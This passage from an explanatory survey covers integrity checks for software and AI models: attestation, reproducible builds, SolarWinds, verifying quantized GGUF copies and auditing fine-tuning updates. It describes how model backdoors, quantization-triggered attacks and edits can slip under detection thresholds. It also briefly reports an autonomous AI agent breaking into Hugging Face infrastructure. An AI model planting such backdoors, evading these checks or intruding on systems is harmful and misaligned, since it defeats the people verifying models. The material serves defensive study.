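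*SLEUTH* relies on the same guarantee to avoid the many false alarms that updates would otherwise cause. Its policy permits the package installer to write program files when Ubuntu's update tools started it, because those tools have already verified the hashes of the downloads. However, this also exempts anything harmful that arrives in a properly signed package.

### Remote attestation

An intruder with full control of a machine can interfere with the checker that runs on it. Remote attestation moves the comparison to another computer, the verifier, and uses hardware to make the machine's report hard to forge. The hardware is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds signing keys that software on the machine cannot read.

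As the machine starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one, called a measurement, before handing over control. The TPM does not simply store these measurements. It combines each one with the current value of a register:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software can add to this chain but can't set the register to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase its own measurement after it has started. Once Linux is running, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the chain by measuring programs and libraries before they load. To prevent the machine from replaying an old report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, which the TPM signs together with its register values. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the chain from the machine's list of measurements, and looks up each hash in a list of approved ones.

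Updates break the last of these steps. A new version of a library has a new hash that isn't on the verifier's list, so the verifier can't distinguish it from a tampered library. Ozga and colleagues describe the result as a "high amount of false positives" that makes monitoring unreliable. The operator could add the new hashes before each update, but the researchers found that such a list is hard to prepare because packages depend on one another, the final configuration can depend on the order of installation, and security fixes arrive without notice. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), on software for mobile phone networks, similarly explains that because comparing hashes is deterministic, telling authorised changes from violations depends on keeping the trusted references up to date.

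False alarms can be disruptive here because operators often act on the result automatically. Ozga and colleagues mention restarting or reinstalling machines that fail the check, and Linux can also refuse to load a file it doesn't recognise. According to Peters and Almasi (2021), Keylime, an open-source attestation system, runs continuously in IBM's cloud, where hardware must pass its checks before running any customer's work. IBM uses it to check the firmware and operating system components measured during startup, which probably change less often than the thousands of files IMA can measure later.

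*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 test of Keylime with IMA by Ruffin and colleagues. Unexpected operating system updates made honest machines fail, and five vulnerabilities let attackers avoid detection. Generating the list of approved hashes dynamically reduced these problems. The summary gives no false positive rate, and a rate from one site would not transfer easily to another. Hash comparison itself adds almost no random error, so the rate depends mainly on how often software changes before the list does. A machine that updates every night could fail on most days if someone revises its list weekly.

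Signatures can replace the list. Berger and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the machine report a developer's signature for each file along with its hash. The verifier then needs only the developer's public key and can accept a newly signed version immediately. But Linux distributions did not widely adopt file signatures, and installation scripts still create files that no developer has signed.

Ozga and colleagues therefore built a server that stands between the machine and the software repository. It rewrites unsafe installation scripts so that their effects are predictable, and it signs the resulting files. This worked for 99.76% of the packages in Alpine's two main collections and made the repository 3.6% larger.

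However, a valid signature does not show that a file is current. An attacker who runs one of the download servers can offer an old, properly signed version with a known weakness. The server guards against this by querying several download servers to find out which version is newest. If it queries five, it identifies the newest version even if two give false answers.

### Attesting a property instead of exact bytes

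Signatures still tie the check to particular files. In 2004 two groups proposed checking how the software behaves, since that is what the owner of the data cares about. Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* criticised the industry's plans for attestation and sealing. With sealing, a TPM releases stored data only if the machine's measurements match a recorded state. An update changes those measurements and can lock honest owners out of their own data. Exact hashes also reveal which products a machine runs, and a company could use this to refuse service to people with a rival's operating system.

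In property-based attestation, the verifier asks for a property, such as "this machine keeps each customer's data separate". Bechtold (2005) explains in *Property-based Remote Attestation* that some mechanism then has to translate properties into concrete configurations and back. One way is for an evaluator whom both sides trust to examine a configuration and sign a certificate that links its hash to the property. After an update, the evaluator examines the new version and issues another certificate. The verifier's requirement stays the same, and the verifier never needs to see the hash.

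The method saves work because one specialist maintains the list instead of every verifier, but that specialist still has to judge each new version. Testing every update thoroughly will delay urgent security fixes, while accepting the developer's word means the certificate adds little to the developer's own signature.

In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) tried to avoid certifying each version of a program by checking its behaviour while it runs. They used a language-based virtual machine, which is software that runs programs written for it and can inspect what they do. It might, for example, block a program from sending confidential data to the network. A new version needs no new approval because the same rule applies to it. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and two applications, a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing system.

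The verifier still has to trust the virtual machine, which it checks with an ordinary hash. The exact comparison therefore applies to one component instead of every program, which helps if the virtual machine changes less often than the programs it runs. The virtual machine can enforce only rules that someone has written down and that it can check from inside, so a program may obey all of them and still do harm in a way nobody anticipated.

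### Rebuilding software from its source

All these methods begin with a finished program, but programmers write and review source code, which a compiler turns into the program. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then check that a published program came from the published source.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. The compiler may write the current time into the program, or include files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch is strong evidence of tampering.

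On May 9, 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, began blocking packages that fail a reproducibility check from entering the collection that will become Debian 14, as Rudra (2026) reports in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. Debian (2026) allows exceptions for developers who explain why they can't fix a package.

In its 2026 tests of Debian 14 for the most common type of PC processor, the Reproducible Builds project counted 36,485 packages (95.4%) that built reproducibly and 1,256 (3.3%) that built but came out different. Most of the rest did not build or were unavailable. If a program from the 3.3% doesn't match a build from its source, the mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because honest builds of it also differ. An attacker could therefore hide a change more easily in one of these packages.

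These figures come from tests that build each package twice and compare the results. To detect tampering, someone has to rebuild the package that Debian ships. Reproducible Builds runs a separate service for this, which monitors the official collection and tries to recreate its contents. The service relies on files that record the environment of the original build. Debian designed these files in 2014, and Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, likens them to a bill of materials.

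Reproducible builds can also let a verifier check the approved hashes used in remote attestation. Kettle, a system for proving how a program was built, has one approved hash for each signed release and platform. According to *Kettle* (2026), a verifier can rebuild the release from its published source and add the hash to the approved list only if the rebuild produces the same one. Anyone can derive the hash of a legitimate update this way, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer to supply it.

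### SolarWinds

In 2020 attackers used software updates to get into thousands of organisations. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that compiled Orion, SolarWinds's program for managing computer networks. The security company CrowdStrike found that they had installed a program there that waited for a build to start. The program checked one source file's hash against a stored value to confirm that the file was the expected version, then replaced it with a copy containing a backdoor. After the build, it restored the original. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and released it in updates between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

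A customer with a file integrity checker would have seen Orion's files change and found a ticket for the update. The new hashes would have matched the official package, and the signature was valid. Remote attestation based on signatures would have passed too. Ozga and colleagues state that such systems assume developers build packages honestly and protect their keys. SolarWinds itself signed the altered program, so the attackers did not have to steal the key. An evaluator who ran the update for a few days would probably have noticed nothing, because the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks.

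The approval records were also accurate, since SolarWinds had approved the release and its customers had approved the installation. But the source code that SolarWinds programmers could review did not contain the backdoor. If the build was reproducible, rebuilding Orion from that source on a clean machine would have produced a program whose hash differed from the release's. Outsiders could not run this check because the source code was private. If the attackers had changed the stored source instead of swapping a file during the build, the rebuilt program would also have contained the backdoor and the hashes would have matched.

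The security company FireEye, itself a customer, exposed the attack in December 2020. Its investigation began when staff questioned a second phone registered to an employee's account.

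## Verifying quantized copies of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. At full precision, these models are often too large for an ordinary computer, so many people run a smaller, quantized copy that someone else made. The developer may have signed the original, but the signature doesn't cover the copy because its bytes are different. To check whether the copy's maker also altered the model, a user could quantize the original again and compare the two files. However, the files often differ even when the maker did nothing except quantize the model.

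*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, October 2026) measures how many popular copies an outsider could check this way and estimates how much tampering the innocent differences could hide.

### What a model signature covers

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A program computes the hash of each file in a release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. It lists these hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole release.

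Developers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a service that lets them sign with an existing online account and records each signature in a public log. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore because developers have no long-lived key to protect, and anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files. But developers who use it depend on the security of their account and of Sigstore itself. In December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed an already repaired flaw that had let anyone with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely.

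The companies that wrote the standard were among the first to use it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A month later, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the signing software. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype in which Kaggle, the company's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed each model during upload in the name of the uploader's account.

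Users of an unsigned model have to trust whoever hosts the files. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models. Users of a signed model could confirm themselves that its files had not been altered.

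The person who makes a quantized copy can sign it too, but a validly signed copy can still contain a backdoor, as the SolarWinds updates did. To connect the copy to the developer's weights, someone has to redo the quantization and compare the results.

### How block quantization works

Liu and Tsai studied files in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on personal computers. Common GGUF quantization methods divide the weights into small blocks and store one scale per block and a short code for each weight, instead of storing every weight in 16 bits. Multiplying the code by the scale gives an approximate weight. A 4-bit code can take 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7.

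The quantizer tries several scales and keeps the one that brings the restored weights closest to the originals. Here are four weights under two candidate scales:

| Original weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.12 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.24 |
| −0.60 | −6 | −0.60 | −5 | −0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

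*The weights are invented. Real blocks are larger, and the common 4-bit format also stores a minimum for each block.*

At a scale of 0.10, the first weight is off by 0.04 and the last by 0.02, so the squared errors add up to 0.0016 + 0.0004 = 0.0020. At 0.12, the second weight is off by 0.04 instead of the first, and the total is again 0.0020. The two scales are equally good, so the file will contain either the codes 4, 2, −6, 0 or the codes 3, 2, −5, 0, depending on which scale the quantizer picks. In real files, the competing scales are mostly much closer together, so the choice barely changes the restored weights.

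Some publishers also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics that they collect by running the model on sample text. The quantization program uses it to count errors on influential weights more heavily when it searches for a scale.

### How rounding changes the stored bytes

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It rounds the product, 5.6088, to 5.61 before subtracting and gets 0.01. Many processors can also multiply and add in one fused operation that rounds only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Real quantizers keep more digits, so the discrepancy is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied scales a quantizer picks.

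The compiler determines whether a program fuses these operations, and its default depends on the processor. Recent versions of llama.cpp fuse them by default on Arm processors, such as those in new Apple computers, but not on the x86 processors in most PCs, because the basic x86 instruction set has no fused operation. *Reproducible floating-point results*, a paper for the C++ standards committee, explains that banks have a similar problem when they run the same pricing and risk models on different processors.

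Liu and Tsai quantized one model with 1.5 billion weights into four formats on an Arm machine and an x86 machine. With default settings, three of the four files differed between the machines. The fourth, in a format that stores 8-bit codes and does not search for a scale, matched. Each machine produced identical files in ten repetitions, so the differences were not random. When Liu and Tsai compiled llama.cpp with fusing turned off, all four files matched.

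Turning fusing off barely reduced the model's quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 for the 4-bit file made with fusing off and 10.744 for the default one. This 0.06% rise was too small to distinguish from zero in the test, although Liu and Tsai measured it on only one model and one format. A developer had found the cause and the remedy before them, and proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn fusing off for everyone, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

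Publishers have to make every machine round in the same way or record how their own machines rounded. Removing timestamps and similar details, as Debian's developers do, doesn't help because the differences between copies are in the weights themselves.

### A survey of 198 popular repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no weights. For each of the others, they read the header of one file and the model card, which is the publisher's written description. None of the 198 repositories recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the file exactly.

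| What an outsider needs | Repositories that supply it (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and any importance matrix | 148 |
| The version of llama.cpp that made the file | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type and rounding setting | 0 |

The first figure is a lenient count, because the parent model's public weights qualify even when the file comes from a fine-tuned version. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself has to offer full-precision weights. All 19 version numbers were in model cards, and 18 of them came from two publishers' standard templates.

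The zero is due more to the file format than to the publishers. GGUF has no standard field for the compiler or its settings, so no header could have passed, and publishers had little reason to add these details to their model cards. For 44 of the 198 files, Liu and Tsai had also not shown that the build environment affects the bytes.

If the record is missing, a verifier can still check the file by guessing the environment, rebuilding the file and comparing hashes. If the hashes match, the guess was right and the file is what an honest quantizer would have produced, but if they differ, the verifier can't tell whether the guess was wrong or the file was tampered with.

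### Rebuilding eight files

To test how much a verifier can do with the available information, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each. All four repositories belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp version. Liu and Tsai compared the rebuilt files with the published ones tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of the several hundred tables that hold a model's weights). They left out the header because the quantizer records in it where the importance matrix was stored on the publisher's disk.

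They could rebuild only one of the eight files from what the model cards disclosed, and none of the 4-bit ones. The cards left out the rounding setting and the recipe, meaning the precision that the publisher chose for each tensor. A file labelled 4-bit usually keeps some tensors at higher precision, and this publisher's choices differed from llama.cpp's standard ones for three of the four models. The recipe, at least, is easy to find, because the header of the finished file lists the precision of every tensor.

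The table gives the number of matching tensors on the x86 machine, where the default build of recent versions already has fusing off.

| Model | 4-bit file, model card only | 4-bit file, with recipe | 8-bit file, model card only | 8-bit file, with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
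| Qwen3.5 4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 339 of 339 | 339 of 339 |

With both details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86. The exception came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts its calculations to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of machine, compiler and setting but did not find the one the publisher had used. Had they not known about rounding, they might have mistaken 169 mismatched tensors in one file for extensive tampering.

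On the Arm machine, five of the eight files matched. Two of the 8-bit files failed because of a single tensor containing blocks of zeros. The two kinds of processor stored different codes for these blocks, but any code multiplied by a scale of zero gives zero, so the models were numerically identical even though a hash comparison would have flagged them as different.

Another problem was that Liu and Tsai could not exactly reproduce the importance matrix from the sample text that its model card linked to. None of the 186 entries in their recomputed matrix matched the published values exactly, although the typical difference was only about 1 part in 18,000. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors in a file that they could otherwise rebuild perfectly. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own matrix.

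### Telling honest differences from edits

If a rebuilt copy doesn't match exactly, a verifier can still check whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai measured how far each weight moved, in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. They first compared two untampered 4-bit versions of the 1.5B model, one made with fusing and one without. Only 0.22% of the weights differed, and their median shift was 0.014 standard deviations.

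The tampering test changed randomly chosen codes by one step, the smallest possible edit. The median shift was about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times the shift from honest rounding differences. Those differences mostly alter a block's scale slightly, which moves its weights by a small fraction of a step. An attacker has to move each edited weight by a full step, even when editing fewer weights.

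The size of a shift is therefore a good clue to its cause, but it can't show whether any single weight was tampered with. The model has about 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, so 0.22% is about 2.4 million innocent changes. About 1% of these, or 24,000 weights, moved by 0.26 standard deviations or more, nearly as far as a typical edit. If an attacker had changed only 100 weights, almost all the large shifts would still be innocent, consistent with Axelsson's arithmetic on rare intrusions.

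The test counts large shifts across many weights. For each tensor, Liu and Tsai calculated the share of weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. In the honest comparison, the median tensor's share was 0.018%. They then added more and more random edits until the test could reliably separate edited tensors from honest ones, meaning an AUC of at least 0.99 in each of five trials. The smallest share of edited weights that met this standard, the detection floor, was 0.02%. It was lower for the 5-bit format, at 0.005%, and higher for the 6-bit format, at 0.05%, because a single step in that format is often too small to count as a large shift.

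A second test measures only the largest shift in the whole model. It is meant to catch an attacker whose changes are large but too few to affect the count. Moving a single weight's code to its farthest possible value produced a shift only slightly larger than the largest in any of the honest 4-bit comparisons.

### Why the detection floor rises

The 0.02% floor applies when the verifier knows which two builds produced the files. Other untampered pairs differ more. The share of large shifts was 0.034% with an importance matrix, and 0.13% to 0.19% between the reference file and an x86 build tailored to its own processor. A verifier who doesn't know how a publisher built a file has to allow for all of these differences to avoid false alarms.

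Liu and Tsai therefore set a whole-model limit of 0.19%, the highest value among five honest pairs. An attacker whose build causes few rounding differences can use the rest of the allowance for edits.

| Builds the verifier must allow for | Share of large shifts in honest files | Random edits that could pass as innocent |
|---|---|---|
| One known pair | 0.018% | About 200,000 |
| Any of five pairs | Up to 0.19% | About 2 million |

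Each additional build the verifier accepts can raise the limit, allowing more edits to stay below it. Tripwire's rules for log files involved the same trade-off.

There is little evidence on how often the limit raises false alarms. Liu and Tsai set it to the highest value among the five pairs, so none of those pairs could exceed it. The only independent check was one published file, which passed, but one file is far too few to estimate a false positive rate. All the measurements come from one family of models.

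The figure of two million edits is the number of weights changed and does not measure damage. Random single-step edits would probably give an attacker little control over what the model does. The more serious weakness is that the statistic can completely miss edits chosen for a particular effect, as Liu and Tsai confirmed in a small test.

### Exact rebuilding

For this reason Liu and Tsai recommend exact rebuilding and use the statistics only to describe the problem. If every untampered build produces the same bytes, any edit changes the hash, whatever its size or purpose. The verifier then needs no threshold, because there is no benign variation to allow for.

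Under their proposal, the person who quantizes a model signs a manifest of everything that went into the file, including hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the llama.cpp version and the compiler settings. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and publish their results in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Ordinary users only have to look up the result. If the build is reproducible, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a file that doesn't match its manifest.

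Existing standards don't yet require all of this. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signing both full-precision and quantized weights. According to Liu and Tsai, the draft also records a hash of the quantization program, but someone with a different computer can't use a hash to build an equivalent program. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires a record of which importance matrix was used to produce a file.

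Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would be cheaper, but it works poorly against small changes. Suppose that a file has N groups of weights, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier rebuilds k at random. The chance of hitting at least one altered group is then at least

1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million groups of 256. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would have to rebuild about 810,000 groups for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer's hash covers the whole file, so the verifier would also have to download the entire original, about 14 gigabytes, to confirm that the sampled parts were genuine, and at that point it is simpler to rebuild every group.

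Exact rebuilding also has practical limits. The agreement between machines was observed on only two platforms and a few versions of llama.cpp, and the blocks of zeros show how easily it can fail. Liu and Tsai did not test methods that quantize on graphics processors, where exact agreement may be impossible. They suggest hardware attestation of the program and its inputs for those methods.

### A harmful original or calibration file

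A perfect match shows that the quantizer did what the manifest describes, but it gives no assurance about the original weights. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Liu and Tsai cite, showed that someone can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. The quantization itself follows the manifest, so everyone who rebuilds the copy gets the same harmful file and reports a match. Testing the original might not reveal the malicious behaviour, because it appears only in the quantized copy. Liu and Tsai did not get a working attack when they ran the published code on a small model, but they treat the threat as real and say rebuilding cannot detect it.

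The importance matrix has the same weakness. It influences which scales the quantizer chooses, and the publisher usually supplies it. The manifest specifies the matrix, so a rebuilder who follows it uses the same one and can't tell whether someone designed it to do harm. A verifier could recompute the matrix from the sample text, but the honest recomputation already differed from the published version in every entry, so the verifier would again have to decide how much disagreement is innocent.

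Developers can avoid the third party by making the quantized copies themselves. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models in several quantized formats. Users of those files have to trust IBM's build system instead of an unknown quantizer.

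## Defining which changes to a fine-tuned model are allowed

Unlike quantization, fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour. A bank might pay a cloud company to fine-tune an open-weight model to answer its customers' questions. The new weights will differ from the originals on purpose, so the bank needs a rule for which differences to accept. Researchers have written such rules for both a model's answers and its weights.

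### Test inputs that react to any change

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) proposes a check for customers who upload an image classifier to a cloud company and can then only send it pictures and read the labels. The company might secretly run a compressed version to save money, or an intruder might retrain the model to misidentify anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. Before uploading the model, the customer prepares a few pictures whose labels are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, and records the labels the correct model gives them. The customer later sends the same pictures to the cloud, and any label that differs from the recorded one indicates that the model has changed.

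To make such a picture, a program starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels slightly to increase the sensitivity

S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

where f(W, x) stands for the model's outputs when it has weights W and receives picture x. S adds up the squares of how fast each output changes as each weight changes. The picture has to stay close to the original photograph, or the company could recognise it as a test.

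Suppose a classifier has two weights and answers "stop sign" whenever 0.50x₁ − 0.40x₂ is positive. For the input (1.00, 0.20), the sum is 0.420. If someone changes the second weight from −0.40 to −0.41, the sum falls to 0.418 and the answer stays the same. For the input (0.81, 1.00), the same change lowers the sum from 0.005 to −0.005, and the answer changes. The second input is a better test because its larger x₂ gives the weight change more effect on the sum, and its original sum was closer to the boundary between the two answers. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes looking for each of these properties as the two basic ways to find sensitive inputs. A method by He and colleagues uses the first.

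A picture can't reveal a change to weights that play no part in processing it. He et al. therefore chose sets of pictures that together activate as many of the network's units as possible. With three pictures, the check missed each of three kinds of retraining attack at most about 0.01% of the time. Compression was harder to detect. The check missed it 49% of the time with one picture and 0.04% of the time with eight. These rates come from 10,000 draws of test pictures, not from 10,000 different attacks.

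He and colleagues guarantee that the check raises no false alarms, for two reasons. Their models are deterministic, so an unchanged model always gives the same picture the same label. They also count any change to the weights as a breach, including compression that barely affects accuracy, so an alarm about a changed model is never false. But an update that the customer approved would also set off the alarm, and the customer would have to prepare new pictures.

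Even the first condition may fail on newer systems. When an input is near a boundary, small rounding differences can change the model's output just as small edits can, so a company could set off the alarm by moving an untouched model to different chips.

### Fingerprints that should survive ordinary processing

Gao and colleagues call such fingerprints fragile. Robust watermarks, which developers use to prove ownership, should instead survive any processing by a thief. Semi-fragile watermarks should survive permitted processing but break under malicious changes.

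Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, brought this idea to neural networks. Their method searches for test pictures that minimise

Loss = Loss₁ + α × Loss₂

Loss₁ is small when the model gives the test picture its true label. Loss₂ measures how far the model's raw scores for the test picture lie from its scores for a natural picture with the same label. A larger α makes the test picture behave more like an ordinary one, whose label stays the same under mild changes to the model, while with a smaller α it can lie closer to a decision boundary, where more changes to the model alter its label.

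Yuan and colleagues report that the method detected malicious tampering with an accuracy of up to 100%. It tolerated fine-tuning, quantization and pruning (removing weights that matter little) with an accuracy above 75%. If the latter figure is the share of permitted changes that pass, up to one in four could raise a false alarm, far too many for a company that updates its models often. *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion method that also locates the tampering, so the owner can repair only the damaged part.

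Fine-tuning is on the list of permitted processing, but it is also a common way to plant a backdoor. The watermark can distinguish permitted fine-tuning from fine-tuning that plants a backdoor only if they affect the model's answers to the test pictures differently, which an attacker will try to avoid. Nearly all research on these fingerprints concerns image classifiers, as Gao and colleagues point out, so there is little evidence about language models.

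### A declared class of permitted updates

An owner who has the weights, or a proof about them, can state a more exact rule. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes one for cases like the bank's. In its example, a cloud service promises to fine-tune a model only with small LoRA adapters but secretly makes a larger change to plant a backdoor. An auditor has to detect this without seeing the weights, which the service may want to keep confidential.

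The scheme starts from a base model W₀ that everyone trusts. The service produces new weights W*, and the difference is Δ = W* − W₀. Shang and Chen call Δ "drift" even when an attacker caused it, so this section calls it an "update". Before fine-tuning, the parties agree on a policy that gives each block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer, a class of permitted updates.

| Class | Condition | Fine-tuning that fits it |
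|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε | Training that penalises large changes |
| Low-rank | rank(Δ) ≤ r | LoRA adapters |
| Sparse | ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k | Methods that change only a few weights |

The spectral norm ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of the longest vector that the update Δ can produce from an input of length 1, so it limits how much Δ can add to a layer's output. A matrix has rank r or less if it is a sum of r products, each of one column and one row. The last condition is on the number of weights that changed.

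Take a block with four weights, 0.50 and 0.20 in the first row and −0.30 and 0.40 in the second. Here are three possible updates to it, with a semicolon between the rows:

| Update Δ | Spectral norm | Rank | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.03, 0.04; 0.06, 0.08) | 0.11 | 1 | 4 |
| B: (0.10, 0; 0, 0.10) | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| C: (0, 0; 0, 0.60) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

*The weights are invented.*

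Update A is the column (1, 2) times the row (0.03, 0.04), so its rank is 1. Its spectral norm is the length of the column times the length of the row, √5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11. Update B multiplies every input by 0.10, so its norm is 0.10, but its rank is greater than 1 because it can't be written as one column times one row. Update C changes one weight by a large amount.

A norm limit of 0.12 rejects only C, a rank limit of 1 rejects only B, and a limit of two changed weights rejects only A. A policy can also apply several limits to the same block.

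### Proving membership without showing the weights

The service publishes a commitment to the new weights, a short string that commits the service to them without revealing them. The auditor already has one for the base model. The service then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the auditor that the committed weights satisfy the policy and reveals nothing else. Shang and Chen designed a different proof for each class, but each one tests the update with random numbers that the service can't choose.

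For a low-rank update, the service turns Δ into a polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of the matrix. Update A becomes

0.03 + 0.04Y + 0.06X + 0.08XY = (1 + 2X)(0.03 + 0.04Y)

The service commits to the two factors before anyone picks the random point at which to compare the two sides. At X = 3 and Y = 5, both sides equal 1.61. Update B becomes 0.10 + 0.10XY, which has no such factors, so a dishonest service would have to commit to false ones. The chance that the two sides would then match at a random point is at most D/q, where D is the degree of the polynomial and q is the number of values that X and Y can each take. Cryptographers make q so large that this chance is negligible.

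For a sparse update, the service commits to a list of which weights changed and by how much. The proof multiplies each weight by its own random number, adds up the results, and checks whether the list accounts for the change in the total after fine-tuning. Suppose the service made update B, which adds 0.10 to the first and fourth weights, but listed only the first change. With multipliers of 3, 1, 4 and 2, the total changes by 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.50, but the list accounts for only 0.30. An incomplete list passes a single check with probability 1/q.

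The norm proof adds up the entries of Δ after giving each a random plus or minus sign. It repeats this m times and shows that no total is larger in size than

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ))

where δ is the error probability that the auditor accepts.

| What the proof covers | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit, one layer | 20–40 KB | 14 ms |
| Rank limit of 8, one matrix | 4–10 KB | 5 ms |
| Limit of 100 changed weights, one block | 3–5 KB | 9 ms |
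| A whole model with 7 billion weights | 3.8 MB | 310 ms |

Shang and Chen produced the proof for the whole model in 8.2 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. A general-purpose proof that ignored the structure of the update would exceed 1 GB. Shang and Chen expect that producing proofs for models with 70 to 500 billion weights will remain an engineering challenge.

### Errors at the edge of the class

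The norm proof is weaker than Shang and Chen report. They state that it rejects any update more than 10% over the limit ε, with an error probability δ below 2⁻³⁰. But when δ is that small, τ is more than 6.5 times ε. If ε is 0.12, τ is at least 0.78. Update C changes a single weight, so every random total is either 0.60 or −0.60, and C always passes even though it is five times the permitted size.

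The same proof can also reject honest updates, because the random totals grow with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), while the policy limits the spectral norm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an update that multiplied every input by ε would have a spectral norm of ε but a Frobenius norm of 64ε, so its totals would typically be about 64ε, far above τ. Defining the policy with the Frobenius norm would fix this error but not the first.

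Rank limits have a different weakness, which is that even a small rounding error can raise an update's rank. If rounding turned the 0.08 in update A into 0.081, the rank would rise from 1 to 2. An honest service that merges a LoRA adapter into the base weights and then rounds the result could fail a rank test, unless the test allows for rounding. Quantizing the finished model would cause more trouble because it changes almost every weight.

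The scheme also assumes that the commitment to the base model is correct and that the random numbers are generated honestly. The low-rank proofs depend on a setup procedure that uses a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. Methods without such a setup produce proofs that are larger and slower to verify. The proof covers only the weights that the service committed to, so the bank needs separate evidence that the service is running those weights.

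Shang and Chen suggest chaining proofs when a model is fine-tuned several times, with each proof comparing the new version with the previous one. The chain records where the model came from, but the permitted changes can add up. After ten rounds that each stay within a rank limit of 4, the total update can have a rank of 40. An attacker could spread a large change over many rounds, much as an intruder can gradually shift the baseline of a traffic monitor that relearns it every week. The auditor can prevent this by also requiring a proof that compares the model with the original base model.

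### Whether a permitted update is harmless

Shang and Chen argue that limits of this kind make attacks harder. They say, citing earlier studies, that planting a backdoor or removing safety training typically takes larger or more widespread changes than ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker has to choose between a weaker attack and a greater risk of detection. They acknowledge that a model within the limits can still behave harmfully, since a small change in the weights can have a large effect on its behavior.

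The 48 backdoored LoRA adapters in Bulut's experiment show that a low-rank change can be malicious. LoRA adapters have low rank by construction, so a policy that permitted adapters of that rank would have accepted all 48. The policy would still have stopped the service from rewriting whole layers, but an attacker who can plant a backdoor with an ordinary adapter doesn't need to do that.

Shang and Chen's detection results concern updates that break the policy. For example, the rank proof rejected an update whose rank exceeds 8 with a probability above 99.999%. Their experiments don't show how much the limits hinder attackers. Measuring that would require giving attackers a fixed limit, recording how often they still succeed, and counting how many honest fine-tunings the same limit rejects.

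### Who sets the limits

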